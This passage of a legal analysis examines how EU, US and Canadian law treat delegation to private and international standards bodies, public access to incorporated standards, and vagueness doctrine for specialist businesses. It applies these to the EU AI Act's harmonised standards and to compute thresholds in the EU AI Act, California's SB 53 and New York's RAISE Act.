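The appeals courts that upheld the Lacey Act treated its reference to every country's wildlife laws as Congress's own policy choice. Documents written by international organisations have caused more concern. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), an environmental group wanted the US Environmental Protection Agency to obey limits on the pesticide methyl bromide that countries had agreed at meetings under an ozone treaty. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to treat those later agreements as binding domestic law because doing so would raise serious constitutional questions about assigning lawmaking to international bodies. It avoided those questions by reading the treaty as leaving enforcement to international negotiation.

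US drug law gives an international body more influence. When a United Nations commission adds a drug to the lists in a 1961 treaty, the Controlled Substances Act requires the Drug Enforcement Administration to control it in the United States too. The agency skips the usual rulemaking and chooses the domestic schedule that best meets the treaty obligation. An American official signs every order but can't decide to leave the drug uncontrolled.

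That is weaker approval than in *Consumers' Research*. The FCC could reject its company's figures, even if it rarely did, but here the statute compels the agency to act, much as the original horseracing act compelled the FTC to approve rules it disliked. An AI law that required an agency to adopt each new international standard would have the same weakness, even though the agency's name would appear on every change.

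### Essential choices in EU law

The EU's main rule is in Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, may let the Commission supplement or amend only "non-essential elements" of a law. They must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of that power.

The Court of Justice explained what counts as essential in *Parliament v Council* (2012), a dispute about patrols at the EU's sea borders. The rules allowed border guards to stop and search ships and detain people on board. The court held that such rules involved political choices and interfered with fundamental rights so seriously that the legislature itself had to decide on them. A choice can therefore be essential because of its effect on people, even if it appears in a technical document about running an operation.

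Article 290 applies to the AI Act's compute threshold. The Commission may change the figure of 10²⁵ operations through a delegated act, which cannot take effect if Parliament or the Council objects in time. The legislators can also revoke the power. There is a good case that the number is non-essential, because the Act targets models with high-impact capabilities and uses the threshold only to create a presumption about which models have them. The case would weaken if the Commission lowered the figure so far that it covered models nobody thought especially capable.

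### *Meroni* and the short selling case

Article 290 covers only powers delegated to the Commission. The traditional limit on delegating to anyone else comes from *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two Belgian private-law bodies run a scheme that made steel producers share the cost of imported scrap. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged a demand for payment.

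The Court of Justice ruled for the company. It held that an institution can delegate clearly defined executive powers whose use it can supervise against objective criteria, but not wide discretion to make economic policy, because the recipient's choices would then replace those of the institution that the treaty made responsible. The court also objected that the two private bodies had escaped duties that bound the High Authority, such as giving reasons for decisions.

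The court relaxed this doctrine in *United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014). An EU regulation allowed the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency, to ban short selling, a way of betting that a share's price will fall. The United Kingdom argued that the regulation gave ESMA too much discretion, and that the treaty let the legislature delegate general rulemaking only to the Commission or the Council.

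The court rejected both arguments. ESMA could act only against a threat to financial markets or financial stability that crossed borders, and only if national authorities had not dealt with it adequately. It had to consult other bodies, and its measures were temporary. These conditions allowed courts to review what it did. The judges also held that Article 290 is not the only lawful way to give a body power to make general rules.

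The 2014 decision helps expert agencies a great deal, but private standards bodies much less. The court pointed out that the EU legislature had created ESMA, whereas private law governed the bodies in *Meroni*. A private body might still receive a sufficiently narrow power, but the decision does not suggest that the distinction between public and private bodies has disappeared.

### A harmonised standard as part of EU law

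The EU Court of Justice considered the status of European technical standards in a dispute over a damaged building in Dublin. James Elliott Construction had built a youth centre on crushed rock supplied by Irish Asphalt. The rock contained pyrite, which can swell, and the building's floors and ceilings cracked. The contract dispute depended partly on an Irish standard that reproduced a harmonised European one, so Ireland's supreme court asked the Court of Justice whether it could interpret the European standard.

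In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), the EU Court of Justice held that it could interpret a harmonised standard because such a standard "forms part of EU law" once the Commission has published its reference in the Official Journal. A private organisation had written the text, but an EU directive set the requirements that the standard had to serve, and the Commission had started, managed and supervised the process. It made no difference that builders could prove compliance in other ways.

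The judgment supports both sides of the delegation dispute. It treats harmonised standards as part of EU law, which makes it hard to argue that they are only private advice. But it also describes a process with considerable public control, which *Meroni* requires. The court's Advocate General, who advises the judges before they decide, had called the system a "controlled" delegation to a private body. The judges did not discuss *Meroni*, so it is uncertain whether they would accept every standard that goes through the process.

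The ruling also limited the effect of the standard's presumption of conformity. The presumption helped products circulate within the EU, but it did not oblige an Irish court to find that the rock was of good enough quality under the contract.

### Articles 40 and 41 of the AI Act

The AI Act uses this approach for high-risk AI, such as software that ranks job applicants. The Act states its requirements broadly. A provider, the company that puts the AI system on the market, must reduce the AI system's risks until what remains is "acceptable", and the AI system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Harmonised standards are supposed to turn these words into methods and tests.

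In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private associations whose members are national standards bodies, for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality and human oversight. A joint committee of the two associations drafts the standards, and the national bodies vote on them. The Commission then checks each standard against its request and, if the standard meets it, publishes the reference in the Official Journal. Article 40 then gives systems that meet the standard a presumption of conformity. A member state or the European Parliament can object to a standard, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw a reference.

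This check resembles the FTC's first, inadequate power over horseracing rules, because the European Commission can't rewrite a standard it dislikes. But the Commission has more control than the FTC had, because it judges the standard against a request it wrote, and it can refuse the result. It also publishes a reference to a dated edition, so CEN and CENELEC can't change the legal effect by revising their text unless the Commission makes a new decision. The delegation objection that defeated Pennsylvania's "most recent edition" wording is therefore much weaker here.

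Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline, depart from what it asked for or pay too little attention to fundamental rights. The Commission must also find that no reference to a suitable harmonised standard has appeared in the Official Journal and that none is likely to appear within a reasonable time. A committee of member states' representatives reviews the draft. Compliance with the specifications creates the same presumption of conformity as compliance with a harmonised standard, and the Commission repeals them if a harmonised standard on the same subject later replaces them.

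The fallback means the EU does not depend entirely on a private author, although writing good specifications would require technical staff and time. Delay has been a problem. The first AI standard to pass the Commission's review, on quality management, became applicable only in October 2026, and it covers how a provider organises its compliance work. For most of 2026, a provider that wanted an approved standard on accuracy or human oversight had none to follow.

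### Whether companies can refuse the standard

The usual answer to the delegation objection is that harmonised standards are voluntary. A provider can ignore the standard and show in its technical documentation how else it has met the Act's requirements. This route is available in practice for most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment, because the provider assesses its own system whether or not it follows a standard. However, a provider that ignores the standard gives up the presumption of conformity and takes on more work and legal risk.

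The choice is narrower for biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. Under Article 43, a provider that fully applies the harmonised standards or common specifications may assess its own system. One that does not must pay an independent assessor, known as a notified body, to examine it, so a small company may not be able to afford to decline the standard.

Under Article 41, a provider that departs from the common specifications must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. This wording comes close to making the specifications a minimum duty. It is easier to defend than the same wording would be for a private standard, because the Commission writes the specifications.

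In *Fra.bo v DVGW* (2012), the Court of Justice looked at how a voluntary standard worked in practice. DVGW, a private German association, certified fittings for water pipes, and German law presumed that certified fittings were acceptable. DVGW later added a 3,000-hour test to its standard. Fra.bo, an Italian manufacturer, did not supply a successful result, and DVGW cancelled its certificate. Fra.bo could in theory have obtained an individual expert report instead, but the national court had found this route of little or no practical use, and most customers in Germany bought only certified fittings.

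The court concluded that DVGW in effect controlled access to the German market, so the EU's rules on the free movement of goods applied to it. The case was about trade barriers, and the court did not decide whether Germany had delegated too much power. Still, it would be strange to treat a private body as a regulator when it blocks imports but not when someone challenges the delegation of power to it. If no other route to compliance is practical, saying that the standard is voluntary is a poor answer to that challenge, and the defence has to rest on the Commission's control over what the standard contains.

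Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), argued that much of the real rulemaking under the Act would happen through standardisation, and that bodies with little experience of fundamental rights would end up making value judgements. Supporters of the system can answer that the Act sets the goals, and that the Commission can reject or replace a standard. This answer is convincing for a standard on how to keep logs or format test reports, but less so for one that fixes how much more often a recruitment system may wrongly reject women than men. The EU legislature has said only that the remaining risk must be acceptable. Under the reasoning of the 2012 border case, such a decision may be too important for the Commission to make, let alone CEN and CENELEC.

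## Whether those bound can find and read the current version

People may be unable to read a rule even when a public body wrote it. In *Heinrich*, the European Commission wrote the rule itself but never published the text. Later disputes concern documents that anyone can buy, and courts have had to decide whether selling them makes them accessible enough.

### Tennis racquets and cigarettes

In September 2005, security staff at Vienna airport decided that the tennis racquets in Gottfried Heinrich's cabin baggage were prohibited under EU rules. He boarded anyway, and they ordered him off the aircraft. The published rules banned "bludgeons", such as baseball clubs "or similar instruments". The Commission had put further measures in a separate annex, which it amended in 2004. According to *A list of articles prohibited on board aeroplanes cannot be enforced* (2009), a press release from the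 Court of Justice of the European Communities, the EU's highest court, the Commission did not publish the annex even though it had acknowledged that passengers needed clear information about prohibited articles.

The court held that the annex could not bind individuals. Judge Timmermans (2009), in *Gottfried Heinrich*, explained that people must be able to "ascertain unequivocally" their rights and obligations, so an EU act cannot be enforced against them until it is properly published. This applied whether the annex bound passengers directly or required member states to bind them.

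The aviation rules allowed secrecy for some measures, such as acceptance tests for security equipment, but not for the list of banned items. A similar distinction could matter for AI. A testing body may want to keep its test questions secret so that developers can't train a model on them. A developer can understand a duty to submit a model for testing without seeing the questions. A secret pass mark would be harder to defend, because the developer would not know how safe the model had to be.

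Two cases about cigarettes raised a harder problem, because the text was available from standards bodies but missing from the Official Journal. A 2014 EU directive limits the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide that cigarettes may emit, and requires laboratories to measure them by methods from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a private body. In 2018 a Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking asked the national regulator to enforce the limits using a different method, arguing that the ISO method did not account well enough for smokers covering part of the filter.

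In *Filter cigarettes* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld a directive that referred to ISO standards, because the reference was clear, precise and predictable in its effect. But the standards themselves could bind the general public only if the EU published them in the Official Journal. They did bind manufacturers, which could get the official text through national standards bodies.

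The same cigarette could therefore be measured in two ways. The manufacturer had to use the ISO method, but the foundation could ask a court to apply a method that better reflected how people smoke. The Rotterdam District Court then ruled for the foundation. On appeal, the Dutch judges asked whether that ruling was right given that the foundation had obtained the ISO standards.

In April 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Nederlandse Voedsel- en Warenautoriteit and Others* (2026) confined the foundation to the ISO methods because the foundation had access to the official text. The court also required free access to such standards for people in the foundation's position. The court's *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026) defines this as access that is general, effective, without charge and non-discriminatory. The EU must bear the cost when it imposes obligations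 through international standards to protect interests such as health.

The 2026 judgment therefore puts less weight on formal publication and more on whether a particular person had the text. Under that judgment, someone who refused to buy a standard has not had access to it, and the EU could no longer defend itself by pointing out that the standard was on sale. It is less clear whether a manufacturer can refuse to pay, because the 2022 judgment accepted that companies have sufficient access through national standards bodies, which normally charge.

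### Free access to harmonised standards

In *Public.Resource.Org v Commission* (2024), the EU court considered harmonised standards, which, unlike the compulsory cigarette standards, companies can usually decline to follow. Two nonprofits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the Commission for copies of four standards, three on toys and one on testing the nickel released by objects that touch the skin. The Commission refused in order to protect the publishers' commercial interests, including their copyright, and a lower EU court upheld the refusal in 2021.

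The higher court set aside that judgment and annulled the Commission's refusal. It relied on *James Elliott*, which had treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The presumption of conformity was important to this reasoning. It gives a manufacturer that follows a standard a legal advantage, so the manufacturer's customers and competitors need to read the standard to check whether the product complies. They still need to read it if the standard is called voluntary, though that label may weaken an objection to who wrote it.

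According to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2024), the judgment left open whether the Commission must publish every standard in full or only hand over copies on request, and whether harmonised standards keep their copyright. The 2026 cigarette judgment helps with the first question, since access that depends on a slow individual request is hardly "general" and "effective". It does not settle the second, and CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed it partly because it left copyright alone.

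People can now obtain harmonised standards through a Commission website after creating an EU login, but access can be slow or incomplete. In its decision on one request, the European Commission (2025) said it had missed its deadline for a first reply. The applicant complained on 29 July 2024 and received the reply on 13 November. The Commission had only the English cover and foreword of a 2001 standard on environmental labels.

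ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have objected to these disclosures and sued the European Commission in December 2024. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-631/24* (2025) lists their arguments, including that the European Commission should have consulted them and assessed the public interest in international standards separately from harmonised ones. The 2026 cigarette judgment weakens the second argument where EU law makes an international standard compulsory, but the argument has more force where a harmonised standard only borrows from an international one.

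National standards bodies have interpreted the 2024 judgment narrowly. *The end of the “paywall” for standards?*, an article by KAN, a German commission on workplace safety and standardisation, reports that 3,614 of the 24,982 European standards managed by CEN and CENELEC were harmonised in early 2026. DIN, Germany's standards institute, offered 446 of them free on its national platform. Users can read these online but need a paid licence to download or print them.

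The law may soon become clearer. At a March 2026 hearing, the Commission's head of standards policy said one aim of a planned reform was to put the court's rulings into practice, according to the EESC (2026), an EU advisory committee. By early October the Commission had proposed a regulation to replace the EU's 2012 law on standardisation, but the EU's legislators have yet to adopt the proposal. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) lists access to harmonised standards among the problems that prompted it.

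### "Reasonably available" in the United States

US federal law also addresses the concern in *Heinrich*. The publication statute, section 552(a)(1) of title 5 of the US Code, stops agencies from enforcing an unpublished rule against anyone who lacked "actual and timely notice" of its terms. It also requires an incorporated document to be "reasonably available to the class of persons affected".

The statute does not mention price. In 2012 the administrative lawyer Peter Strauss and others asked the Office of the Federal Register to require free online access to incorporated documents. The office declined in 2014 and instead required agencies to summarise each document and explain how people can get it. An agency can generally satisfy the office by pointing to a publisher that sells the document and a government reading room that holds a copy.

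Nina Mendelson, in *Private Control over Access to the Law* (2014), argues that this practice focuses too much on regulated companies, which can often afford a standard and may even have helped write it. But a safety rule also affects consumers, workers and neighbours, who can't judge whether an agency protects them well without knowing what the rule requires. The Dutch foundation, for example, sold no cigarettes, but it needed the test methods to argue that the limits were too weakly enforced.

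Strauss, in *Private Standards Organizations and Public Law* (2013), objects that a publisher gains a monopoly once the government makes its standard compulsory, because nobody can comply by buying a competitor's. Strauss favours an approach closer to the European one, in which the regulation states the duty and the private standard is one way to meet it. That would reduce the publisher's power, but the 2024 EU judgment shows it would not end the dispute over access.

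*Milice v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2021) could have tested the statute. In September 2019, the commission revised its safety rule for infant bath seats to require that all seats meet a standard from ASTM International, a private publisher. Lisa Milice, who was expecting a child, objected that the government had put the law's content behind a paywall. Judge Rogers called the case "a broadside attack" on incorporating private standards, but the appeals court dismissed it because Milice had filed too late. The court did not decide whether a paid standard is reasonably available to parents.

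US copyright law can also allow free access to standards. Public.Resource.Org, one of the two organisations in the EU case, also posts American standards online without permission, and ASTM and two other publishers sued it. In *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org* (2023), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that posting standards incorporated into law, free and for noncommercial purposes, was fair use, an exception to copyright. The court did not decide whether standards lose their copyright when they are incorporated into law. KAN reports that in April 2026 an appeals court in Philadelphia also gave fair use priority in ASTM's dispute with UpCodes, an online service that publishes building codes.

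These rulings allow people to share a standard, but they do not oblige an agency to provide it. Someone who relies on volunteers to post the standard may find an old edition or no copy at all. The EU judgments give people a claim against a public institution, which protects them better when a penalty depends on the exact wording.

### Who pays for a free standard

Standards bodies reply that their documents cost money to produce. Many use sales to pay staff and run the committees on which outside experts serve. For this reason, *Is it really all about the money*, an academic article on the 2024 EU judgment, predicts serious consequences for European standards organisations. If sales collapse, the public might get free access to standards but find them out of date because nobody has the money to update them.

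The evidence so far is less alarming. DIN's sales arm told KAN that it had not yet seen a financial loss, partly, it said, because the judgment had been interpreted narrowly. Only about one in seven CEN and CENELEC standards is harmonised, so most of their catalogue can remain on sale. In 2023, the American appeals court was also unconvinced that free posting had seriously harmed the publishers' market.

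Other sources of funding also have drawbacks. Slovenia now uses taxes to help fund its standards institute, which spreads the cost fairly but makes the institute depend on the state budget. The British, French and Spanish bodies earn most of their revenue from services such as certification and training. DIN avoids certification to remain neutral, and lets ministries or industry associations sponsor free access to some standards. Sponsorship by an AI industry association would make the standards free to read, but might give companies more influence over which tests the committee writes.

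A cheaper compromise is to let people read a standard without copying it. *Accessibility of Documents Incorporated by Reference in Federal Regulations*, from Canada's Standing Joint Committee for the Scrutiny of Regulations, describes an American website that did this for standards from twelve organisations, though participation was voluntary and the collection incomplete. The American Bar Association asked Congress to require at least online reading access, with the agency getting permission from the copyright holder. CEN and CENELEC (2025) also support "free readability", provided they keep their copyright. Reading access is probably enough for fair notice, which only requires that people can learn the rule, but it is less useful than a copy to an engineer who has to apply a long standard every day.

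### Canada's accessibility rule

Canada's Statutory Instruments Act covers both dynamic references and access to the documents they incorporate. Before 2015, the parliamentary committee and the Department of Justice disagreed about whether regulators could adopt outside documents "as amended from time to time" without Parliament's express permission. The committee thought this gave the regulator's power to whoever amended the document. Parliament settled the matter in June 2015 with section 18.1, which allows both static and dynamic references. Section 18.4 confirms that the government need not publish the incorporated document in its official gazette.

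In return, section 18.3 requires the regulator to ensure that the document is "accessible". Under section 18.6, nobody may be convicted of an offence or face an administrative sanction over an incorporated document unless, at the time of the alleged breach, the document was accessible as section 18.3 requires or was "otherwise accessible to that person". This protection is useful for business regulation because it covers civil penalties as well as crimes.

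The act does not define "accessible", and the Standing Joint Committee for the Scrutiny of Regulations soon disputed its meaning with the environment department. A regulation on chromium plating incorporated an ASTM standard that was sold online for US$48, in English only. The department answered that accessible does not mean free or bilingual, and that the industry knew the standard well. The committee asked when a document would ever be inaccessible on that view, and complained that it would mean Parliament had legislated "in vain".

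The committee overstated this point. Even the department's reading would exclude a confidential or out-of-print document. The committee also recommended amending the act to require free access, which suggests that the existing wording does not clearly require it. The committee's practical argument is stronger. US$48 is a minor expense for a plating company, but buying all 36 outside standards incorporated in the rules on transporting dangerous goods would have cost about $7,000. The committee also thought the defence in section 18.6 was a poor substitute for access, because people should not have to go to court to find out what the law required.

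Canada, the EU and the United States all treat an informed company differently from an uninformed one. Canada goes slightly further than the American rule on actual notice or the 2026 cigarette judgment. It only requires that a document be accessible to the person, so a company that could easily have bought the document may lose the defence even if it never did. A large AI developer with the relevant standard on its own servers would therefore be very unlikely to escape a penalty by arguing that the text was not free. A small company or a member of the public would have a better argument.

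### Access to AI standards

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for how an organisation manages its AI, including the policies, risk assessments and internal audits it should have. ISO sells the standard and shows only the opening parts free online, so a reader can see its definitions but not its main requirements without paying. The NIST profile in the Texas safe harbour is free on a government website. Texas also accepts other recognised risk-management frameworks, so a company might use ISO/IEC 42001 instead, but it does not have to buy the standard to gain protection.

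A US federal agency that made ISO/IEC 42001 compulsory could probably meet the "reasonably available" test, as the Office of the Federal Register applies it, if the standard were on sale and a copy were open to inspection. Section 552(a)(1) would not apply to a state that did the same, but the state would have to satisfy its own publication rules and the due process guarantee. A court that followed *Dougall* would ask whether ordinary people could realistically find the text. In the EU, the reasoning of the 2026 cigarette judgment suggests that if a law made the standard compulsory to protect health or similar interests, the public would have to be able to read it for free.

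People have a stronger claim to read the European standard on quality management for AI, EN 18286:2026, because it is a harmonised standard. Under the 2024 judgment, they can demand to read it even though providers may choose another way to comply. Access matters not only to providers but also to people such as a rejected job applicant who may want to know whether the provider of an AI recruitment system followed the standard it relies on for its presumption of conformity.

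Access is less certain while a standard is being written. The EU court's reasoning applies only once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the Official Journal. Providers that want to prepare earlier may have to buy a draft or join a national committee. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (November 2026) announced that ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho had asked the Commission to act on the bodies that write these standards. More open drafting would give companies earlier warning, but they could still have to pay for the final text.

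Readers may also need other standards to understand the one a law names. ISO/IEC 42001 depends on ISO/IEC 22989 for some of its vocabulary, and a technical standard on testing may refer to several others. Free access to the first document does not help much if a reader has to buy the second. Under ISO's drafting convention, a dated reference means that edition only, and an undated one means the latest edition. Part of what a law requires can therefore change even if the law names a fixed edition of a standard, because that edition may contain an undated reference to a document that is later revised.

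The court in the 2024 case did not have to decide whether free access extends to these nested documents. Its reasoning supports access when people can't check compliance without the nested document, and gives less support when that document supplies only background. But ISO and IEC's objection to disclosing international standards is strongest for nested documents, because neither the EU legislature nor the Commission has named them directly.

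Readers also need old editions. If a regulator investigates in 2030 whether a provider complied with a standard in 2026, the provider needs the 2026 text, which a website that shows only the current edition will not have. If the provider read the standard on a platform that blocks downloads, it will not have kept a copy either. The Commission's missing text of the 2001 environmental standard shows that even a public institution may not have a complete archive.

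US federal practice handles this fairly well for incorporated documents, because an agency must file a copy of the approved edition with the Office of the Federal Register. For dynamic references, the Standing Joint Committee for the Scrutiny of Regulations recommended that Canadian regulators provide every former version free of charge, keep the documents in a central repository and list them each year. It also suggested that a dynamic reference should lapse unless the regulator renews it periodically, so that an official has to check how the document has changed. An AI regulator could keep such an archive without adopting the renewal requirement, and the archive would cost little if the regulator obtained the publisher's permission when it first chose the standard.

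## How precise a technical rule must be for a specialist business

A company can have the current text of a rule and still not know what it requires. Courts in the United States and Europe tolerate more of this uncertainty when a rule applies to a trade whose members can study it, ask questions about it or pay for advice. AI developers belong to such a trade, so they start at a disadvantage when they argue that a rule is too vague, although expertise resolves only some kinds of uncertainty.

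### The two limbs of the vagueness test

The U.S. Supreme Court restated the vagueness test in *United States v. Williams* (2008). A law is void if it fails to give a person of ordinary intelligence fair notice of what it prohibits, or if it has so few standards that it encourages discriminatory enforcement.

Lawmakers may use a trade's vocabulary because people in that trade know what the words mean. The Court accepted this in *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926) but still ruled for the contractor. Oklahoma required builders on public projects to pay at least the "current rate" of daily wages in the "locality", and a builder that paid less could be fined or jailed. Employers in any one area paid a range of wages, and nobody could say where a locality ended. An experienced contractor knew all the rates but could not tell which one the law meant. Washington's later wage law avoided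 this problem by requiring the highest union rate.

The second part of the doctrine concerns the people who enforce the law. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that required people who wandered the streets to show police "credible and reliable" identification, because each officer could decide what was credible. The Court called guidance for enforcers the more important part of the doctrine. The regulated party's expertise does little to solve this problem. Even if a developer's engineers understand training data perfectly, an official could still accept one company's disclosure and reject a similar one from its rival.

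### The sliding scale in *Hoffman Estates*

The leading case on how much clarity a business can demand concerns Flipside, a shop in Hoffman Estates, Illinois, that sold records, smoking accessories and novelties. A village ordinance required a licence to sell anything "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". Licensed shops had to record each buyer's name and address, and a violation carried a fine of $10 to $500. Flipside did not apply for a licence or ask the village which items were covered, and instead sued to have the ordinance declared void.

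In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled for the village. Justice Marshall explained that how clear a law must be depends on the kind of law. Economic regulation can be less precise because it usually has a narrow subject, because businesses have to plan and can be expected to read the law first, and because a business may be able to ask the regulator what a rule means. Courts also tolerate more vagueness when the penalty is civil, because a mistake has less severe consequences. Requiring that the defendant acted knowingly can also make up for some vagueness, particularly when the concern is fair notice, because it protects people who misunderstood the law in good faith.

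The last factor, which Marshall thought was perhaps the most important, makes the standard stricter rather than looser. A law must be clearer if it threatens constitutional rights such as free speech.

The Court found the ordinance clear enough even though it treated the law as almost criminal. Marshall read "marketed for use" as covering only a shop that deliberately sold items for use with drugs, and Flipside had displayed pipes near magazines about drugs. The Court also held that a business whose conduct a law clearly covers cannot complain that the law is unclear for others. On selective enforcement, the village had not yet enforced the ordinance against the shop and could still adopt regulations to make its standards more precise.

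On most of these factors, an AI developer is owed less clarity than an ordinary person because it employs lawyers, plans training runs months in advance and usually faces civil rather than criminal penalties. Disclosure laws are the exception because they compel a company to publish statements, which raises a free speech question.

The distinction between civil and criminal penalties is less secure than it was in 1982. In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), the Supreme Court applied the strict criminal standard to a deportation law because deportation is so severe. Justice Gorsuch, concurring, questioned whether civil laws should get a lower standard at all, since many civil penalties today are harsher than criminal ones. Under the EU AI Act, a provider of a general-purpose model can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A US court that followed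 Gorsuch would not apply a weaker standard of clarity to a penalty of that size just because the legislature had called it civil.

### Professional care under the European Convention

The European Court of Human Rights took a similar position in a criminal case. Michel Cantoni managed a French supermarket that sold products such as vitamin C and antiseptics. French law reserved the sale of medicines to pharmacists, and the courts convicted Cantoni of breaking that monopoly. The statute defined a medicine by how a seller presented it and by what it could do to the body. France had copied this definition almost word for word from a European directive. French trial courts had disagreed about whether products like these were medicines.

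In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights found no violation of Article 7, the source of the legality principle. It held that how foreseeable a law must be depends on its content, its field, and the number and status of the people it addresses. A law can be foreseeable even if people need legal advice to understand it, especially if they are professionals, who are used to being cautious in their work and can be expected to take special care in judging its risks. The court also accepted that many laws are unclear in borderline cases, as long as they are clear in the large majority of cases.

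Cantoni could have got a useful answer from a lawyer, because France's highest criminal court had consistently taken a broad view of what counted as a medicine. Professional care is less useful when there are no earlier decisions to consult, but the European Court still expected it in *Soros v. France* (2011). French courts had convicted the investor George Soros of insider dealing after he bought shares in a bank that he knew a group of investors hoped to take over. He argued that the law did not clearly cover people with no professional connection to the bank. No French court had decided a closely comparable case, but the European Court held, by four votes to three, that an experienced investor should have seen the risk and been particularly careful.

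*Soros* is the more worrying precedent for AI developers, who will face the first decisions on almost every rule that applies to them. A lawyer could tell a developer that a term is uncertain, but not how a court will interpret it. Under *Soros*, that warning may be enough to make a later penalty foreseeable. The close vote suggests the court had reached the limit of what it would expect even from a sophisticated professional.

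The European Court mainly asks whether the defendant could have foreseen liability. Under US law, arbitrary enforcement is a separate ground for striking down a law, so a specialist company that loses on fair notice can still win on that ground.

### Prison sentences under a technical list

The scale is hardest to defend when breaking a technical rule can lead to prison. US export law is a good test because exporters must compare their products with a long list of military items. The Arms Export Control Act lets the President decide which items belong on the United States Munitions List, and the State Department maintains the list. Willfully exporting a listed item without a licence is a crime.

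Many entries describe a category of goods without naming products. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, considered one such entry in *United States v. Wu* (2013). The entry covered components "specifically designed" for military electronics. Zhen Zhou Wu and Yufeng Wei ran a business that bought electronic parts from American suppliers and sent them to China. A jury convicted them of breaking several export laws, and the trial court sentenced Wu to 97 months in prison and Wei to 36.

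The defendants argued that the act and its list were too vague to tell an exporter which parts needed a licence. The First Circuit disagreed. The government had to prove that the defendants knew their conduct was unlawful, so the law was unlikely to punish an innocent mistake. An unsure exporter could also ask the State Department to classify a part before shipping it. The knowledge requirement and the chance to ask the agency are two of the factors from *Hoffman Estates*, and the court applied them to a serious crime.

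But the court set aside the convictions on two counts about phase shifters, electronic parts used in some radar systems, because the trial judge had wrongly treated the State Department's view that they were on the list as conclusive. The jury should have decided whether the parts matched the published description. An agency may explain a technical category, but its classification does not settle the question in a criminal trial.

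Four years earlier, the Seventh Circuit had reversed a conviction under the same list in *United States v. Pulungan*. Doli Pulungan had tried to send riflescopes to Indonesia without a licence. The list covered riflescopes "manufactured to military specifications" but did not name the model. At trial, an official testified that the State Department had determined this model met the description. The department had not published that determination, and the official did not explain the reasons for it.

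Judge Easterbrook compared this to keeping a designation in a desk drawer and bringing it out only for a criminal trial. Knowledge of optics would not have told an exporter about the designation. The court formally reversed on the narrower ground that prosecutors had not proved Pulungan knew the scopes needed a licence. He had lied about where they were going, but he seems to have believed, wrongly, that the United States still had an arms embargo on Indonesia, so the lies were consistent with trying to hide a breach of that embargo.

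Pulungan and Wu could both have asked the State Department for a classification, so that procedure doesn't explain why one conviction failed and most of the others survived. The difference was the evidence of what the defendants knew about the export rules. A knowledge requirement may protect a specialist business better than a more detailed list, since a long list of technical terms will always leave some products near a boundary.

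### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold seems to solve these problems because it replaces an adjective with a number. The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. California's SB 53, a law on the safety of the most advanced models, uses more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, uses 10²⁶ in its amended form.

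Developers commonly estimate training compute by multiplying the model's number of parameters by its number of training tokens, then by six. Parameters are the values the model learns, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. The six is an approximation based on how many operations each parameter takes part in per token, which is about two when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training software works out how to adjust the parameters.

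Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

The model is 10% below the EU line. It would reach that line with about 16.7 trillion training tokens and the American line with about 167 trillion. An engineer can calculate this before training starts, so the developer has excellent notice of roughly how close the model is to each line.

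The difficulty is in deciding which operations to count. The table applies five methods to the same model.

| What the developer counts | Operations | Share of the EU line |
|---|---|---|
| The main training run, by the usual estimate | 9 × 10²⁴ | 90% |
| The same run, plus fine-tuning on 100 billion tokens | 9.06 × 10²⁴ | 91% |
| The same run, plus the work of generating 6 trillion of its tokens with another model of equal size | 1.02 × 10²⁵ | 102% |
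| The same run, including calculations that the hardware repeats to save memory | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 120% |
| The same run, plus that of a second, identically trained model merged into it | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 180% |

Fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of data, usually adds little to the total computing power used to train a model. It matters mainly because a different company may do it. If a small firm fine-tunes a large model that another company trained, the law has to specify whether the original developer's computing power counts toward the firm's total. SB 53 includes fine-tuning and other material changes in the count, but it defines a frontier developer by the computing power the developer itself used or intends to use. The small firm therefore has a good argument that SB 53 does not cover it.

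Generating synthetic data, which is text an AI model produces for training, can push a model over the computing threshold. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so producing 6 trillion tokens with a 100-billion-parameter model takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. A recital in the EU AI Act's explanatory introduction includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning in the total. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but recitals are not themselves rules. This one also leaves open how to treat text that the developer generated and discarded, or bought from a company that never disclosed how much computing power it used. SB 53's definition does not mention synthetic data.

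The memory-saving case is awkward because it concerns the main training run. Many developers save memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again when needed. This adds about two operations per parameter per token to the six in the usual estimate, so the chips perform about eight. A developer can therefore be below the EU line by the usual estimate but above it when the chips' actual operations are counted. "Computation used for its training" could reasonably mean either figure.

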